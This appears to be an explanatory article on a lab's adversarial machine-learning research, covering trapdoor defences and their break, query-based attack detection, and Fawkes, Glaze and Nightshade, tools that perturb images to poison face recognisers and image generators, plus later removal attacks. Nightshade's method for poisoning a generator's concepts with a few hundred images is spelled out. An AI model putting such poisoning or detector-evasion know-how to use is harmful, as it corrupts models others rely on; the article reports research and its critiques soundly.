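An attacker who uses adversarial examples doesn't have to tamper with the model, because every classifier has natural weak spots. If the attacker knows the model's internal values, they can search for a slight change to an input that exploits one. By 2019 researchers had proposed many defences, and others had broken most of them. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) proposed letting the attacker succeed, but at a weak spot the defender had chosen.

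Their defence plants backdoors, which they call trapdoors, in the defender's own model. An attacker searching for a way to make the model mislabel an image tends to find a trapdoor, because it is easier to exploit than any natural weakness. The resulting image causes internal activity in the model much like the activity a trapdoor causes. The defender records the typical activity for each trapdoor and rejects any input whose activity is too similar.

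Shan and colleagues put a trapdoor on every label of four models and ran six standard attacks. The trapdoors caught at least 94% of the adversarial examples while wrongly rejecting 5% of normal inputs, and they lowered accuracy by about one point at most. An attacker might look for the trapdoors with Neural Cleanse, the lab's earlier defence. It detected none of them, because no label stands out when every label has a backdoor.

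The main doubt was about attackers who know that the trapdoors exist. Before publication, the team gave its code to Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher who had broken many earlier defences. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Carlini measured how often the detector rates an adversarial image as more suspicious than a clean one. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and the defence had scored at least 0.97 against earlier attacks. Carlini brought the score below 0.02, which means the detector nearly always rated the clean image as more suspicious. He did this without altering the images any more than the original tests allowed. When set to flag 10% of clean images, the detector caught none of his attacks.

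Carlini broke the defence in two and a half hours using well-known methods. His first attempt followed a formula that Shan and colleagues had already tried without success, and he couldn't explain why it worked for him. The defence also failed when he assumed that the attacker did not know the trapdoors' signatures. These failures matter more than the 94% detection rate, because that rate was measured against attackers who did not try to avoid the trapdoors.

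Shan and colleagues reported in their final paper that the attacks broke the basic version. They added more trapdoors and had the detector check randomly chosen neurons, and early results suggested this might help. Carlini did not test the amended version, so he called his break partial.

### Blacklight: watching the queries

Many attackers can't see inside the model they want to fool, so they send it slightly altered versions of one picture, often thousands of times, and look at the answers. Ordinary users rarely do this, so *Blacklight* (2020) detects attacks by computing a compact fingerprint of each incoming image and looking for earlier queries that are nearly identical.

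In the lab's tests, Blacklight often detected an attack after a handful of queries, long before the attack could succeed. The team also simulated attackers who learned the exact best direction for each change and so needed far fewer queries than real attackers. Blacklight detected 100% of the simulated attacks modeled on one standard method and 81% of those modeled on another. It also remained effective against several countermeasures, including larger changes that people could see.

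The team designed those countermeasures itself, and the honeypot defence had also passed its developers' tests before Carlini attacked it. A more basic limit is that Blacklight can only catch attackers who need to experiment on the model they are targeting. In the lab's own 2018 transfer-learning attack, the attacker experiments on the public teacher model instead and may send the victim only one finished image, so there is no series of similar queries to detect.

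## How did the lab turn attacks on models into protection for people?

In the lab's earlier work on poisoning, an attacker altered the training data and the model's owner was the victim. From 2020 the lab used similar techniques to let people alter their own data as a defense against anyone who trains a model on it without permission. The lab's tools add protective perturbations, changes that people barely notice but that move an image a long way in a model's feature space. A model trained on the altered images learns something false from them.

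### Fawkes and the wrong face

By early 2020 the company Clearview AI had collected more than three billion photos from the web to build a face recogniser. Earlier ways of hiding from such systems, such as printed glasses or brightly patterned clothes, usually required full access to the recogniser. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) proposed changing the photos people post so that a recogniser trained on them would fail to identify their real faces.

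Fawkes uses a feature extractor, the part of a recogniser that turns a face into a list of numbers. It first looks through public photos of other people and picks someone whose face is very different from the user's by that measure. For each of the user's photos *x*, it takes a photo *t* of that other person and searches for the change *δ* that minimises

distance(*Φ*(*x* + *δ*), *Φ*(*t*)), subject to |*δ*| < *ρ*

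Here *Φ* is the feature extractor, |*δ*| measures how visible the change is, and *ρ* is the most the user will accept.

Suppose, to simplify, that feature space is a line. Alice's real face is at 2 and Bob's is at 4, and Fawkes has moved Alice's online photos to 9. A street camera's new picture of Alice lands at 2. The nearest photos on file are Bob's, so the recogniser labels her as Bob. The stranger whose face guided the change doesn't need to be in the database, but somebody else in it has to be fairly close to Alice's real face. If the only other person is at 20, the recogniser still labels her as Alice. In the lab's tests, protection was only 68% when the database held two people, but over 99% when it held more than six.

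Protection was weaker when the tracker's feature extractor differed from the user's. The team therefore computed the changes on extractors it had trained to resist small perturbations, because a change that works on those tends to work on others too. This restored protection to at least 95%. The team then uploaded 50 altered photos of one co-author to three commercial services and tested the services on 32 unaltered photos. The table shows how often each service failed to recognise the co-author.

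| Service | No protection | Standard Fawkes | Fawkes with resistant extractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Friends and newspapers also post pictures of the user, and these unaltered photos can seriously weaken the protection. In one test, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the user's photos in the training set were unaltered. The team suggested that the user open a Sybil account, the kind of fake identity that the lab had once tried to detect. The user fills it with pictures of someone else, altered to lie near the user's real face in feature space. With one such account, protection stayed above 87% as long as unaltered photos made up less than 31% of the user's photos. That result assumed the user knew which feature extractor the tracker used. When the user had to guess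 among four, protection was 65%.

### A published photo stays as it is

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues argued that Fawkes had a flaw that no update could fix. Users have to choose their protection before they post a photo, but the tracker can keep the photo for years and choose a recognition model later. The protection therefore has to work against every future model.

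They found that the original Fawkes, released in July 2020, substantially raised errors only on the recogniser it was designed against. Version 1.0, released in April 2021, fooled the newer model it targeted every time and also worked on several others, but it failed against MagFace, a recogniser published a month earlier. Upgrading also didn't help people who had already posted photos. When half of a user's pictures had the old protection and half had the new, the model that version 1.0 targeted made errors only 6% of the time.

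Trackers can also prepare for Fawkes, since anyone can download it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a recogniser to counter Fawkes, and it identified protected users as reliably as unprotected ones. They also found that a single unprotected photo could undo the protection, and many people already have several online. They concluded that people need legislation to protect them, and that Fawkes could even do harm by persuading cautious users to post photos they would otherwise keep private.

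The Fawkes paper had already acknowledged part of this, calling the tool a "first step" and noting that a future workaround would expose images that people had already protected. The lab expected protection to keep pace as recognisers improved, but that only helps with new photos. The commercial results in the table are therefore best read as showing how Fawkes performed for one person against three services in 2020.

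### Artists ask for help

Artists who knew about Fawkes brought the lab its next problem. In an August 2024 episode of Big Brains, Zheng recalled that some of them wrote to ask, "Can you do this for art?" She and Zhao did not understand at first what the artists were worried about, so the artists invited them to an online town hall. Zheng said she was shocked by what she heard there about generators using artists' work without consent. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) dates the first contact to September 2022.

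The main concern was style mimicry, in which someone trains a public image generator further on as few as 20 works by one artist and can then produce new pictures in that artist's style. The extra training takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. Zhao said on Big Brains that this lets anyone take an artist's decades of experience and "wear it like a skin".

The lab surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them artists, and 97% of respondents expected mimicry to reduce some artists' job security. Many artists find customers by posting their work online, but 53% of those who did so had started posting less or expected to. One respondent wrote that they would have "no problem" with AI art if its makers asked permission and paid.

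Fawkes did not work on paintings. A face recogniser's features mostly describe who someone is, but a generator's features must describe everything it needs to redraw a picture, including the objects, their positions and the colours. A small change spread across all of these barely affects the style.

Glaze gets around this by first making a copy of the artwork in a different style, such as Van Gogh's, with the same subject and layout. It then searches for a small change *δ* that makes the original look like the copy to the generator:

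minimise distance(*Φ*(*x* + *δ*), *Φ*(*Ω*(*x*, *T*))), subject to |*δ*| < *p*

Here *Ω*(*x*, *T*) is the copy of artwork *x* in style *T*, and *p* limits how visible the change may be. The artwork and its copy differ mainly in style, so the change affects the style rather than the subject. A generator that trains on the altered works then associates the artist's name with the wrong style. Protecting one picture took about seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

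To test Glaze, the team mimicked the styles of four working artists and a range of historical ones, then asked artists whether the protection had succeeded. For the working artists' styles, the share who said yes rose from 4.6% without Glaze to 94.3% with it. The share was still 87.2% when only a quarter of the artworks in the training set were protected, so Glaze worked much better than Fawkes when some images were unaltered. More than 92% of the artists were willing to post work altered this much, and nearly a third would have accepted plainly visible changes.

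The Glaze paper also contains the lab's closest reply to Radiya-Dixit and colleagues. The team tested Glaze against that group's style of training, and artists still rated the protection successful more than 88% of the time. Shan and colleagues explained that a face recogniser either identifies the right person or doesn't, so weakening a perturbation slightly can be enough to restore the correct match. A generator's pictures change gradually, they said, so even a weakened perturbation can spoil them. This answers one attack on the protection, but not the broader point that a published image has to withstand every later attack.

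### How well does Glaze hold up?

The lab released Glaze in March 2023, and others soon tried to remove its protection. One method, IMPRESS, appeared to succeed. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the IMPRESS developers' code and found that it had little effect for artists whose styles the generator had not already learned well. They also criticised how the developers had evaluated the method.

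In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues produced stronger evidence against Glaze. They trained generators on protected and unprotected works by ten artists and asked crowd workers to compare the results for quality and style. Workers would prefer the picture based on protected art about half the time if Glaze did nothing, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

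The figure was 30% before Hönig and colleagues tried to get around Glaze. They had simply used a different standard training program from the lab's. They calculated that the lab's own results implied a figure of at most 10%. With the most effective of four countermeasures, the median across artists rose to 40%. When they picked the best of the four results for each picture, Glaze made no noticeable difference for most artists. The most effective countermeasure worked about equally well on contemporary and historical artists, so the lab's main objection to IMPRESS did not apply to it.

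The two studies used different judges. The lab considered only artists reliable. Hönig and colleagues wanted to recruit artists too, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose the tools' weaknesses. They argued that the public's opinion also matters because the public buys art. That is fair, although an artist might reject an imitation that a customer would accept. The gap between 10% and 30% is more troubling, because artists can't choose which training program a mimic uses.

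Hönig and colleagues told the lab about their results before publishing them, and the lab released Glaze 2.1 to resist the specific methods they had used. As with Fawkes, the update could not protect copies of images that people had already downloaded. The lab had told users from the start that Glaze was not a permanent solution, and presented it as temporary help while lawsuits and regulation proceeded.

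When the host of Big Brains suggested that it was too late to protect images already online, Zhao disagreed. He said AI companies constantly need fresh data, so artists can replace their old pictures with protected ones and expect companies to collect those. This could affect future training sets, but a company may still have the old copies, and Hönig and colleagues note that internet archives may have them too. Zhao also said that large language models were plateauing for lack of data, but they have continued to improve since the interview.

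### Nightshade: a few hundred wrong cows

Glaze protects only the artists who use it, and only against people who train a generator on one artist's work. Nightshade targets the large general models that companies train on images from all over the web. Researchers had assumed that these models were too big to poison, since attacks on classifiers could require poisoning 20% of the training data, or 120 million images in a set of 600 million.

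In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a model has far less data on any single concept than it has overall. In LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used set of about 600 million captioned images, only about 0.1% have captions that mention "dog". More than 92% of the nouns they counted each appear with less than 0.04% of the images. To change what a model draws for "dog", an attacker only has to outweigh the pictures of dogs and closely related things.

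The simplest way to make an image generator connect the word "dog" with cats is to caption pictures of cats as dogs. This worked, but it took 500 to 1,000 images, and a person or a program could easily spot the wrong captions. Nightshade starts with a real photo of a dog and keeps its correct caption. It has a generator produce a typical picture of a cat, then makes a small change to the dog photo that brings its features close to those of the cat picture. People still see a dog, but a generator that trains on such photos learns to connect the word "dog" with a cat.

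Nightshade needs fewer images because its images all push the model in the same direction. Ordinary dog photos vary so much in pose, background and caption that their effects partly cancel out. When the team trained a model from scratch, attacking a concept took, on average, about 2% as many poisoned images as there were clean images related to it.

With 50 poisoned images, Nightshade made models draw the wrong thing 70% to 80% of the time. In one set of tests on Stable Diffusion XL, a popular open model, the rate was 85% with 100 images and 96% with 200. Poisoning the word "dog" also affected related words such as "puppy" and "husky", so users could not avoid the damage by rephrasing their request. Concepts that were not closely related to the poisoned one were almost unaffected.

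These small numbers depend partly on the set-up. The team tested Stable Diffusion XL by updating an already trained model with 100,000 new images. If 0.1% of those showed dogs, the update would include only about 100 clean dog pictures, roughly as many as the poisoned ones. A company that added many millions of images would probably need to take in more poisoned ones for the same effect.

In the paper's most dramatic result, the team poisoned 250 concepts with 100 images each, and the model became worse at drawing everything. By the team's measures, it did worse than a generator from 2017. But the attack took 25,000 poisoned images. Added to an update of 100,000 clean images, they would make up a fifth of the data, the same share as in the older attacks on classifiers.

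### Making unlicensed data expensive

Zheng described Nightshade on Big Brains as a "copyright enforcer" that creators could use collectively. She does not want it to destroy image generators. "If you use the data ethically, your model is fine," she said. But a company that takes poisoned pictures without permission must either find and remove them or accept a worse model. If that costs more than a licence, paying the artists is cheaper.

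Zhao first argues that the alternatives to poisoning data are weak. Website owners can ask companies not to collect their content, and some companies offer opt-out lists, but outsiders have no reliable way to check whether the companies comply. He called these lists a "mirage of consent". He was also unhappy with the licensing deals AI companies had begun to sign, because small sites often had to choose between a low fee and having their work taken for nothing. He hoped poisoned data would give these sites more bargaining power.

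Shan and colleagues argued in the Nightshade paper that even a company that could detect Nightshade might have to leave the protected images out of its training data, which is what their owners wanted. The filters the researchers tested caught fewer than half of the poisoned images.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) challenged both parts of that argument. According to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student, the system identified Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy and also removed the protection. The removal matters more, because a company that can clean poisoned images, rather than just detect them, can use them instead of leaving them out. Zheng's economic case also depends on cleaning costing more than a licence, and it could cost less. Foerster said artists should know that they were still at risk. She also said she wanted to work with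 others on better protection.

Nightshade could still burden companies that don't clean their data or that have to keep updating their tools as the protection changes. It is unclear how large that burden is in practice, because the lab's published tests used models that it had trained or updated itself.

### Captions, paintings and songs

Companies can also replace the captions they find online with new ones written by software. The Nightshade team tested this defence, and it barely helped, because the captioning software still recognised the altered image of a dog as a dog. The lab's later work on adversarial mislabelling targets the captioning software itself. A small change to an image makes the software describe it wrongly, and a generator then trains on the wrong description.

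The lab also began to study whether people can recognize AI-generated work. Anna Ha's 2024 study covered paintings and other images, and in 2026 the lab turned to music. The University of Chicago's *Unmasking AI Music* reports that AI tracks make up nearly half of weekly releases, and that even professional musicians did only slightly better than chance at identifying them.

In response, the lab built Quicksilver, a browser extension and Mac app, with Stanley Wu as lead developer. It checks a song as it plays for traces that AI music generators, particularly Suno and Udio, leave in the sound. The analysis runs on the listener's computer and sends no audio elsewhere. Zhao told Graham Lovelace, who writes the newsletter *Charting Gen AI*, that he had pushed for the tool because he "needed it" and that he was its first user.

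Quicksilver doesn't alter a musician's recordings or interfere with anyone's training data, so it avoids the problem of having to protect a file permanently in one attempt. The developers will have to keep updating it as generators change, but each new version will also work on old songs. The university's announcement gives no error rates, and earlier detectors fell short in Wu's Spotify study. False alarms would be especially harmful because they would label a human musician's work as a machine's.

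Zheng and Zhao launched a nonprofit, Ethical Technology and Computing for Humanity (ETCH), in 2026 to support this kind of work. By then, people in more than 160 countries had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade over 13 million times in total. On Big Brains in 2024, Zheng said she hoped there would soon be no need for either tool, and Zhao said he would love legal protections to make them less necessary.
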